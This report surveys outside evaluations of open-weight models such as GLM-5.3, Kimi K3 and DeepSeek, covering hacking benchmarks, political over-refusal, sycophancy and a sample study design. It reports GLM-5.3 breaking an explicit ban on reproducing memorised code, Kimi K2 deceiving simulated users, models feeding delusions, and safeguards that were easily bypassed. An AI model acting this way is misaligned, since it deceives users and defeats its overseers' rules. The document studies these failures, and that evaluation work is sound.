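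For these tests, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. Several of the tests are private, so outsiders can check the method and the scores but not the questions.

### Kimi K3 before its weights were out

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. They ran only selected hacking tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not elaborate. Moonshot did not release the weights until four days later, so the agencies could not yet have run a downloaded copy the way CAISI had with GLM-5.2. In March, CAISI's parent agency had already looked for companies that could host open-weight models quickly for its evaluations, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry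 Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the top level, which requires running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

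The other test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and nothing happened to a model that set off an alarm.

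The assessment's only finding about behaviour is that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI and UK AISI did not measure K3's honesty, flattery or political answers.

The British institute AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put them 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. It warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but usually complied when the testers tried again.

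### GLM-5.3 and a thirteenfold change in score

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released its weights about two weeks later. At least four outside groups have since tested it, making it one of the most closely examined open models of the year, but they have tested it almost entirely for hacking.

Test settings nearly led Japan's AI Safety Institute to underestimate GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings that controlled how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, including whether the model saw its earlier reasoning again at the next step. GLM-5.3's score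 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

Because the institute changed all three settings together, it can't say which one mattered. If it had published the first result, readers would have thought Z.ai's new model was worse at hacking than the old one. The corrected score is close to those reported by two testers with very different interests, Z.ai itself (about 8.7) and CAISI (about 9.8). CAISI's figure should be higher because it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one.

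The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. In a test closer to everyday behaviour, Irregular asked the model to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code, and explicitly forbade it to write out code it remembered from training. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code anyway and used it to reach the right answer, which grading the answers alone would not have revealed.

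In separate runs without that rule, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successes that Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code, so that reliance is not unique to GLM-5.3 or to open models. Pogorelec says the rule-breaking happened repeatedly but gives no rate.

### Refusals to write about politics

SpeechMap, a volunteer project funded by donations, has the widest coverage of any study here. It asks models to write contentious political material, and a model judge classifies each answer as complete, evasive or a denial. By early 2026, SpeechMap had collected 569,000 answers from 269 models, including Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, Nvidia's Nemotron, Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. All the answers and code are public.

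Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, completed 98.1% of the requests, the highest score SpeechMap had recorded at the time. Mistral later overtook Elon Musk's xAI at the top of the developer ranking. In that update, Moonshot ranked 12th, Alibaba 19th and Anthropic 20th. The score measures how often a model writes what people ask for, not whether the result is accurate.

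The update also shows how much a model's score can depend on the judge. To save money, SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with xAI's Grok-4.1-fast and regraded everything. Only about 5% of the verdicts changed and the average completion rate hardly moved, but some models' scores changed a lot. Under GPT-4o's grading, the open models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had both completed 73.2% of the requests. Grok's grading put Gemma at 67.5% and Qwen at 77.6%. With about 2,100 answers per model, sampling error is only around two points either way, so a ten-point gap would normally look conclusive.

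The Future of Free Speech (2025), an advocacy organisation, ranked eight models using more than 500 prompts that asked for arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints. Like SpeechMap, it found xAI's model the most open and Alibaba's among the most restrictive. But it placed OpenAI second, Anthropic third and Mistral sixth, whereas SpeechMap's first ranking of developers placed them 16th, 18th and second out of 19. The model versions differed, but the choice of topics and the scoring probably matter more, so a claim that one developer's models are "more censored" than another's should name the topics.

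Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the country mentioned. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested requests for material criticising governments and leaders. Models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14% of requests about countries that don't, according to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* lists Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Claude among the models responsible for the gap. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers. So at least one American open model was more reluctant to criticise some foreign governments than its own. The testers sent the prompts from an Australian internet address, outside both the US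 and those foreign countries.

Refusals can also change without a new model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that repeats prompts on more than 400 social issues over time, and ran it on DeepSeek in English and Chinese. They show how DeepSeek replied in February and again in April 2025 when asked to repeat material from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. For an open-weight model, such repeated testing can help separate changes in the developer's service from the behaviour of the unchanged weights.

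### Flattery, delusion and deception

The main public test of flattery in open models is *Spiral-Bench*, the work of one person, Sam Paech. One language model plays a suggestible person drawn to strange ideas and talks with the tested model over many turns. A third model marks where the tested model was protective, for example by pushing back, and where it was risky. The code is public.

The Decoder reported that in the first results, from 30 conversations per model, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored more than 86, while the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 22.4. Kimi K2 had the lowest sycophancy score of all, according to the essay *Kimi K2 personal review part 1*. However, Kimi K2 also plays the suggestible user by default, so it was presumably talking to a copy of itself, and nobody knows whether that made flattery more or less likely.

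Results can change when the simulated users are different. In August 2025, a researcher on the forum LessWrong had a model play nine people with increasingly severe signs of psychosis and observed how other models replied. DeepSeek V3 did worst. Claude Sonnet 4 did quite well, although it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench, and the researcher concluded that it was susceptible to Spiral-Bench's character in particular. A DeepSeek model ranked at or near the bottom in both tests, which makes the finding about DeepSeek's 2025 models more credible than if it came from only one.

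These simulations also use the programming interface rather than the apps that most people talk to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, graded by two research assistants and a model. The results differed greatly. The study covers only ChatGPT, but Moonshot's and DeepSeek's apps may also behave differently from their programming interfaces.

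Paech also runs EQ-Bench, a site that ranks models on creative writing. A model judge scores the stories, so the rankings may not match readers' tastes.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates role-play for a wider range of behaviours. One model plays the user and invents the tools and files that a situation needs, and another model, the judge, scores the conversation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with results for 14 models on 111 scenarios. Kimi K2 was one of three models that deceived simulated users at rates Anthropic found concerning, while Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked at or near the top overall. Anyone can run Petri on an open model with a judge from another company to check whether the choice of judge helped Claude.

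### Evaluators with something at stake

CAISI has a political mandate. President Trump's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and when the centre published its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates". The centre now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

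There are still good reasons to take CAISI's numbers seriously. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. It has also published results that favour Chinese developers. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, but the two agencies work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be.

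The mandate has more effect on what CAISI chooses to test. CAISI measures agreement with the Chinese government's talking points but has published no equivalent for the American government's. Its choice of comparisons also matters. For the GLM-5.2 report's safeguard tests, CAISI tested closed American models with their developers' filters on and Chinese open models with no filters. CAISI discloses this, and the setup matches what people would get from each model in practice. But because only the American models had filters, the results can't show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. An American open-weight model, tested without filters, would have been a useful third case.

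Anthropic has a commercial stake in its rivals' reputations. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but did not get past those of protected Claude models. They concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful protection.

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks for more security checks and at first limited the most sensitive functions to verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. The company also said that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, praised the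 delay as the first by a Chinese lab to be publicly justified on safety grounds.

Both accounts can be true. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without either. Only the training comes with the model, and the model refused none of Irregular's 13 tasks, which suggests that its training offers little protection against hacking. This gives Anthropic's general conclusion some support from a company that doesn't sell a competing model. Anthropic's comparison with Claude is harder to accept as a judgment of the training, for the same reason as CAISI's comparison.

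Smaller evaluators have interests too. SpeechMap wants models to refuse less, and the model it uses to judge answers now comes from xAI, which competes for first place in its ranking. The switch doesn't seem to have helped xAI, whose overall score moved by less than a point, while Anthropic's fell by 3.6 points. SpeechMap kept the old verdicts public, so a sceptic can regrade the answers with any other judge. The Oversight Board oversees Meta, but Meta's Llama was among the models that did badly in its study.

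The table groups the studies by what they measured. Most of the recent work covers hacking and politics, and American and European open models appear mainly in the studies of political refusals.

| Behaviour or ability | Studies, with dates | Open models tested (examples) | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | CAISI, July 2026; UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026; Anthropic, September 2026; Japan's AI Safety Institute and Irregular, October 2026 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | scores and methods; ExploitBench itself |
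| Refusal of dangerous requests | CAISI, September 2025 and July 2026; Agarwal, August 2026; Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek R1-0528, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | scores and methods; Agarwal's logs |
| Resistance to hijacking | CAISI, September 2025 and July 2026 | DeepSeek R1-0528, GLM-5.2 | scores and methods |
| Agreement with Chinese state positions | CAISI, September and December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking | scores and methods |
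| Political refusals | The Future of Free Speech, October 2025; Dai and colleagues, October 2025; SpeechMap, to early 2026; Oversight Board, July 2026 | Llama 4, Mistral Large 3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.1 | all answers and code for SpeechMap |
| Obeying an explicit prohibition | Irregular, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | summary of findings |
| Flattery and encouraging delusions | Paech, 2025; LessWrong study, August 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 | code for Spiral-Bench |
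| Deceiving users or lying under pressure | Anthropic's Petri, October 2025; Agarwal, August 2026 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | the Petri tool; Agarwal's logs |
| Creative writing | EQ-Bench, continuing | Kimi K2 | rankings |

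## Which behaviours remain untested, and why

Developers also publish tests of their own models, and academics publish many more. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) counts what both groups reported about the effects of open and closed models on society. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties.

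### What developers and outsiders report about social impact

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item separately, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

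The table shows, for each topic, the share of release reports that scored 0 and the number of third-party results. A source that tested several models counts several times.

| Topic | Release reports scoring 0 | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
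| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

About half of third-party results concern sensitive content. Third parties reported nothing on working conditions, presumably because only developers know whom they hired and on what terms.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64, but the method exaggerates this gap. Reuel and colleagues scored every release report on all seven topics, including topics the report didn't cover. They searched for third-party studies topic by topic, so the studies they found nearly always covered the topic being scored. The share of release reports scoring 0 is better evidence that developers leave a lot out.

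Developers' reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Reuel and colleagues describe a similar decline for bias and Meta is an example, having reported on bias in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline is less clear in the overall figures for bias, where the average score in the last quarter covered was 1.09, the highest since early 2023. That quarter includes only 11 models, so the average depends heavily on which developers happened to release one.

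After allowing for the developer, country and year, reports on open models had about twice the odds of a higher score on financial costs than reports on closed models, and probably also scored higher on environmental costs. On bias, sensitive content, unequal performance and privacy, the differences were small or too uncertain to interpret. The release reports of Moonshot (0.25), Z.ai (0.29) and the French company Mistral (0.32) had low average scores, but DeepSeek's average of 0.77 was higher than Anthropic's 0.51.

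The researchers also interviewed ten people who develop or run evaluations, half of them at companies. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. An interviewee also said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others blamed a lack of staff and of meaningful tests. Ten people can't speak for the industry, but their accounts are consistent with the many zeros.

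The review covers social impact, which excludes much of what users mean by a model's character. It has no category for flattery, tone, prose style or a habit of doing more than the user asked, so a developer could have measured all four carefully and still scored 0 on every topic. Reuel and colleagues also recorded only whether a report described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

### Tracing recurring claims to their first tests

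The table traces five claims about the character or reliability of open models. The dates come from a search in December 2026, so earlier statements may exist, and "none found" doesn't prove that nobody has run a test.

| Claim | Earliest prominent statement found | First relevant test found | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 flatters less than other models | July 2025 | August 2025 | about a month |
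| Kimi K2 writes better | July 2025 | July 2025 | none |
| Reasoning has not harmed Kimi K2's writing | by December 2025 | none found | a year so far |
| Chinese open models refuse less on Western controversies | late 2025 | already available | none |
| Chinese open models are less reliable over long tasks | late 2025 | late 2025, for average success only | a year so far for consistency |

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. Within days, *fast-following the Moonshot* (2025), an essay on the discussion site The Motte, called its writing "virtually devoid of sycophancy". By the end of August, K2 had the lowest sycophancy score on Spiral-Bench, and in the LessWrong study with simulated psychotic users it did not go along with their delusions at all. A student poster by Chung later repeated that study on models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, though few tests of this kind get even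 one replication.

The claim about K2 has therefore held up fairly well, at least for users with strange ideas, but it doesn't extend to open models in general. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B as blunt with such users, while the open DeepSeek R1-0528 came last. In a study reported by The Korea Times (2025), DeepSeek-V3 sided with a post's author against the community's verdict in 76% of cases, and Google's Gemini 1.5 did so in 18%.

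In August 2026, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* concluded that open models are more likely to be sycophantic than closed ones. It measured how often 17 models reversed their position on a topic. The average was 40% for Mistral's models, 35% for Alibaba's Qwen and 30% for Google's open Gemma, compared with 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. But the open models included very small ones, such as Gemma-2-2B, and the study found that more capable models reversed less. Size and capability could explain much of the difference, so these figures are weak evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

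*FIGS* (2026) did test those two models, along with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and five others, in multi-turn conversations. All eight became less sycophantic when a system prompt told them to prioritise accuracy, so sycophancy also depends on the test configuration.

All these studies use the word "sycophancy", but they measure different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers. In 44 of them, sycophancy included giving up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. Only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or work, and one covered subtler forms, such as quietly lowering the standard for someone's work. A different definition can reverse a ranking. One benchmark in the review rated Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, and another rated Gemini the least. Someone who says K2 flatters less probably means that it praises less,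 and researchers have tested praise much less often than the number of sycophancy papers suggests. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) is a recent paper that does test it.

The claim that K2 writes well was tested from the start, and the essay on The Motte could already cite K2's first place on EQ-Bench. Williams (2025), in *The best Chinese open-weight models*, quotes a narrower claim by the entrepreneur Rohit Krishnan, who thought K2 was the only model whose thinking mode had not made its writing worse. The search found no test of this claim. Comparing writing with and without reasoning is now easier, because a tester can run the same K3 weights with reasoning on or off, whereas K2 and K2 Thinking were separate models.

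The analyst who had compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 mathematics exams made the claim about refusals in the same post, listing less "nannying" on Western controversies among the attractions of Chinese models. The analyst also noted that refusal rates varied widely among both Chinese and Western models. SpeechMap had already collected the relevant data. Its later ranking supports this caveat more than the claim, with Moonshot in the middle and Alibaba next to Anthropic near the bottom.

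One user claimed more specifically that K2 talks openly about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square through Moonshot's API but not on the Kimi website. None of the audits described earlier compared the two.

The analyst also guessed that Claude was more than three times as reliable as the leading Chinese models on complicated tasks, but admitted this was an impression. Other evidence from the time suggests otherwise. Williams cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that K2 Thinking was one of the first open-weight models that could make several hundred tool calls in a row. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* reports that it scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index of multi-step work with tools, one point behind the two leading versions of GPT-5. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came second on a private test of long office projects.

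These scores make a threefold gap in average success unlikely, but they don't measure consistency. A model that always completes the same half of its tasks gets the same average as one that has a 50% chance of completing each task, but the second model would be far more frustrating to work with. The search found no comparison of leading open and closed models that repeated long tasks often enough to tell these cases apart.

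Claims about Kimi got a quick test only when an existing or new general benchmark happened to cover them. Nobody built Spiral-Bench, EQ-Bench or SpeechMap to check what people were saying about Kimi.

### Fast releases and large models

New versions often arrive before a study of the old one is finished. Z.ai released GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 between February and June 2026, and GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek had made about one major release a month for a year and a half, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*. In August 2026, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* still reported on GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Developers can take even longer to publish results. Reuel and colleagues note that OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

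This explains why many findings describe models that people have stopped using. It explains missing tests less well, because some researchers do keep up. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) had results for GLM-5 by March, about a month after its release, and *FIGS* covered GLM-5.3 within weeks of the release of its weights. Once someone has written the prompts and the scoring rule, testing the next version takes little extra work.

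The size of the models makes them hard to run privately. K2 Thinking's files are more than 600 gigabytes, and Williams mentions a Reddit user who ran a compressed version on a personal computer at half a token per second. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes about 22 minutes, and a thousand such answers more than two weeks. K3 is nearly three times as large. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, includes tests of K3 and GLM-5.3 on the developers' own servers.

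Most tests of character don't need such machines, and renting access can be cheap. The LessWrong study put eleven models through 12-message conversations with nine simulated users for about $100. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations.

Cost sometimes affects which models a study includes, but it can exclude closed models rather than open ones. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) left out Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's most expensive models because of their cost, and the closed Qwen 3.5 Plus because Alibaba limited the number of requests. Cost better explains the lack of repeated long tasks, where one attempt can use as many tokens as hundreds of short answers, and the lack of tests with paid human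 readers.

### Behaviours that are hard to score

Of the papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 cover models giving in on facts and only 12 cover excessive praise. Giving in on facts is easier to score because a factual question has a correct answer, so a program can detect when the model abandons it. To find excessive praise, a tester has to decide how much praise the work deserved. Release dates and computing requirements can't explain the gap, since both tests need the same models and roughly the same number of tokens.

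Experts disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 people who work on sycophancy or related subjects, and 94% considered it a significant problem in current systems. Most accepted flattery and unearned praise as examples, but respondents were divided over softened feedback, a deferential tone and the avoidance of criticism, habits a user is likely to notice after a week with a model.

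Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that difficulty of scoring also explains which social impacts get tested. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets more attention because people know how to measure it, while the other categories are "fairly nebulous". Difficulty of scoring fits the pattern better than the other explanations, and it also fits the claims about Kimi. A model judge can rank stories cheaply, if not always well, but there is no agreed measure of whether reasoning has made a model's prose worse.

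### Time, money and motives

Governments pay for tests of hacking, and companies pay Arena and others for evaluations that help them build or choose products. There is no obvious customer for a test of whether one model flatters users less than another. Individuals, often unpaid, did much of the existing work. The LessWrong study, for example, was a side project that took ten days. *Kimi K2 personal review part 1* describes a plan to run Spiral-Bench on K2 and about two Mistral models, which first required setting up the software at home.

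In the post from late 2025, for example, the analyst complained that nearly everyone who discusses Chinese models in public has a reason to slant the evidence. Some Americans play the models down because they dislike the competition. Others talk them up to argue against regulating AI at home or for regulating it internationally, and the Chinese companies are promoting their own products. The post offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and a biased speaker can still be right. But all these people can serve their purpose by making a claim without testing it, and a careful test might contradict them.

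The analyst seems to have had no such stake, but still left several simple experiments on a to-do list. One was to compare how many problems a model solves in a single attempt with how many it solves at least once in 64 attempts. A large gap would mean the model can often find the answer, but not reliably. Another was to give models an old mathematics exam with only a basic prompt, to see how much their published scores depend on the developers' careful set-up. A third was to look for hard but obscure benchmarks that developers never report and so have little reason to train for.

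Testing the missing models would probably have been affordable. The mathematics exam has 30 questions a year, so 64 attempts at each is 1,920 answers. If an answer uses 15,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $3, each model would cost about $86 to test. Time is a likelier obstacle. The analyst tested one missing model, Kimi 1.5, by hand and complained about how long it took. Kimi's score fell by 75% between the two exams, more than any other model's, but the analyst made only two attempts per question and could not control temperature or reasoning length, so the result is weak evidence.

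People often suggest that testers also hold back because nobody reads about null results. This explanation is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. Alarming results do get attention, and Futurism's *Inducing Psychosis* reports that Barclays analysts cited the LessWrong study in a note to investors. But Castillo's null result on pelican drawings got attention too. To know whether null results usually go unpublished, we would need a record of unpublished tests, and none exists for language models.

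### When a company withdraws access

A test of an open-weight model can still depend on a closed one. In an audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal used OpenAI's models to judge its answers and to provide a comparison. On 6 August 2026, Agarwal sent OpenAI questions from WMDP-bio, a public test of biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Agarwal sent more biology material on 8 August and found that day that OpenAI had revoked the account key for "prohibitive biological use".

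The revocation came too late to damage the audit. Agarwal checked the logs and found no answer that OpenAI had refused or cut short because of the flag. Anthropic's filters did more harm to the comparison by blocking 757 of the 1,273 biology questions that Agarwal sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's 26% score on the full set is therefore a poor measure of what it knows. On the questions that got through, it scored 65%, against 89% for K3.

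One revoked key shows that an auditor can lose access for asking the questions an audit requires, even when the questions are public. A single case doesn't show that this happens often. The risk is greatest for tests of dangerous knowledge. A tester who asks models to comment on bad poems is unlikely to lose an account, so withdrawn access can't explain why so few people have tested models for undeserved praise.

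## How to test a reported behaviour

Rohit Krishnan praised Kimi K2's writing and added that "unlike all others thinking mode hasn't degraded its writing ability more". This claim is untested, but one person with a few thousand dollars could test it. The test design below is an illustration, and its results are invented.

### The evidence before any test

Others besides Williams passed on such praise. Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* and *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* both cited "early reports" about the model's writing, and Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* listed writing among its major gains. These four mentions may not be four independent pieces of evidence, because three could go back to the same few users and the fourth comes from the company that sells the model.

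Other users disagreed. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a LessWrong roundup of reactions, one user replied to Krishnan that they recalled GPT-5's writing improving with more thinking. Another, who had built a companion app that gives the model 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of background, thought K2 Thinking wrote terribly.

Published measurements give mixed support to the idea that reasoning makes other models write worse. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and a pair of DeepSeek models with and without reasoning on two writing benchmarks. All of them scored higher with reasoning, by 0.2 to 0.9 points on scores between 71 and 80. On a mathematics exam, reasoning at least doubled nearly every score. The writing gains are too small to show that reasoning helps, but there is no sign of a general decline.

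Human voters gave a different result. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat app chose between answers from two unnamed models. Three Claude models were each rated 26 to 42 points lower with extended thinking than without it. On this scale, which works like Arena's, the version without thinking should win 54% to 56% of the time. However, most of the prompts were everyday chat, and the ratings include a correction for loading time that counts against slow models. Without any corrections, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 had the same rank.

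The type of training may matter more than reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that its thinking models beat models trained to reason about mathematics by 10 to 25 points on average across tests of chat and creative writing.

### Restating the claim so that it can fail

Krishnan's wording could mean that Kimi K2's writing did not get worse at all, or that it got worse by less than other models' writing did. "All others" also covers every model in existence, so one exception would refute the claim. A tester can check this version: "When readers compare a model's answers with and without reasoning, they prefer the answers with reasoning more often for Kimi K2 than for other models."

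This is a claim about a difference between two changes. A tester who showed that K2 Thinking writes beautifully would not have supported it, because K2 already wrote well without reasoning. The number to measure is:

K2's advantage = win rate of K2's reasoning answers − average win rate of the other models' reasoning answers

Each model's reasoning answers are compared only with its own non-reasoning answers. If K2's reasoning answers win 50% of the time and the other models' win 40%, K2's advantage is 10 points. If the advantage is zero or negative, the claim is wrong. The tester should decide in advance how much loss would count as "degraded". For example, if a win rate below 45% counts as degraded, K2 passes if the results rule out a rate that low.

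The comparison models should come from several developers and include the one most likely to contradict the claim. In this test they are Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek's V3.1 and R1-0528, and GPT-5 at low and high effort. If a tester picked only models with a reputation for stiff prose when they reason, K2 would look special however it wrote. GPT-5 is a closed model, so OpenAI may no longer offer that version when someone runs the test.

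K2 and K2 Thinking are separate models, so reasoning may not be the only difference between them. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, quotes Moonshot's description of K2 Thinking as built for four-bit precision. Its prose could therefore differ because of the precision or the extra training. This doesn't matter to someone choosing which K2 to use, but someone who wants to know how reasoning affects prose would do better to repeat the test on the single set of Kimi K3 weights.

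*SyntaxBench* (2026) shows how to report such a test. The researchers ran Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with reasoning on and off, and gave the difference on each task with a 95% confidence interval. In one set-up, Qwen did better with reasoning off. The tasks involved handling individual characters, so the result doesn't apply to prose, but the same reporting format would suit a writing test.

### Prompts and settings

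The test should not reuse prompts from the posts that praised or criticised K2, because those prompts would probably favour the side they came from. The posts can still help the tester choose which kinds of writing to test. For instance, the complaint about the companion app is a reason to include conversations with a long background.

The illustration uses 40 prompts for each of six kinds of writing: short stories, poems, personal letters, opinion columns, plain explanations and conversation in character. People who write these things regularly, and who don't know what the test is about, supply the prompts. They should word the prompts as they normally would, because Itzhak and colleagues found that the details a user adds can change which model wins.

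An existing benchmark would save this work but might test something different. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes one in which each model writes 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and every story must include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a setting and a motivation. This makes the stories easy to compare, but few people ask for stories that way. The benchmark also changed from grades out of 10 to ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, so a model's rating can now change when other models are added, even if its stories stay the same.

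For each model, the tester records the test configuration, the system prompt and the date. K2 and K2 Thinking should run on the same host, because differences between hosts can hide the effect or create a false one. Every prompt asks for a particular length, because otherwise a reader may prefer the reasoning answer just because it is longer. In Scale AI's data, an answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time.

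### How many comparisons are enough

Detecting a small difference requires a large sample. The table uses the conventional two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. This means the test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one in the table.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed to tell it from 50% | Comparisons needed for each of two models, if the other's true win rate is 50% |
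|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,560 |
| 60% | about 190 | about 390 |
| 65% | about 85 | about 170 |

Comparing two models takes more work because both win rates are uncertain. After 780 comparisons, one win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two win rates, each based on 780 comparisons, has a standard error of about 2.5 points. To reduce that to 1.8, the tester needs 1,560 comparisons for each model, or 3,120 in total, which is four times as many as for a single win rate.

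The figures also assume that every comparison is independent. Ten answers to the same prompt are not, because a prompt that suits reasoning once will probably suit it again. A common correction is:

effective number = total comparisons / (1 + (comparisons per prompt − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if results for the same prompt are no more alike than results for different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, 480 comparisons spread over 48 prompts provide only as much information as about 171 independent comparisons. The same number spread over 240 prompts provides as much as 400 independent comparisons.

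The illustration therefore uses 240 prompts and collects two answers per prompt from each version of each model. That gives 480 comparisons per model, for a total of 1,920 comparisons from 3,840 answers. The test would have about a 94% chance of detecting a 10-point advantage for K2 over the average of the other three, but only about a 41% chance of detecting a 5-point one. Judging by the Claude figures, the real effect of reasoning could well be that small, so finding no advantage would not be strong evidence against Krishnan.

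Forty readers could judge 48 pairs each, with 12 pairs from each model. A reader who dislikes the style of reasoning models would then affect all four models about equally. At five minutes per pair and $20 an hour, the reading would take 160 hours and cost $3,200.

### Hiding the names

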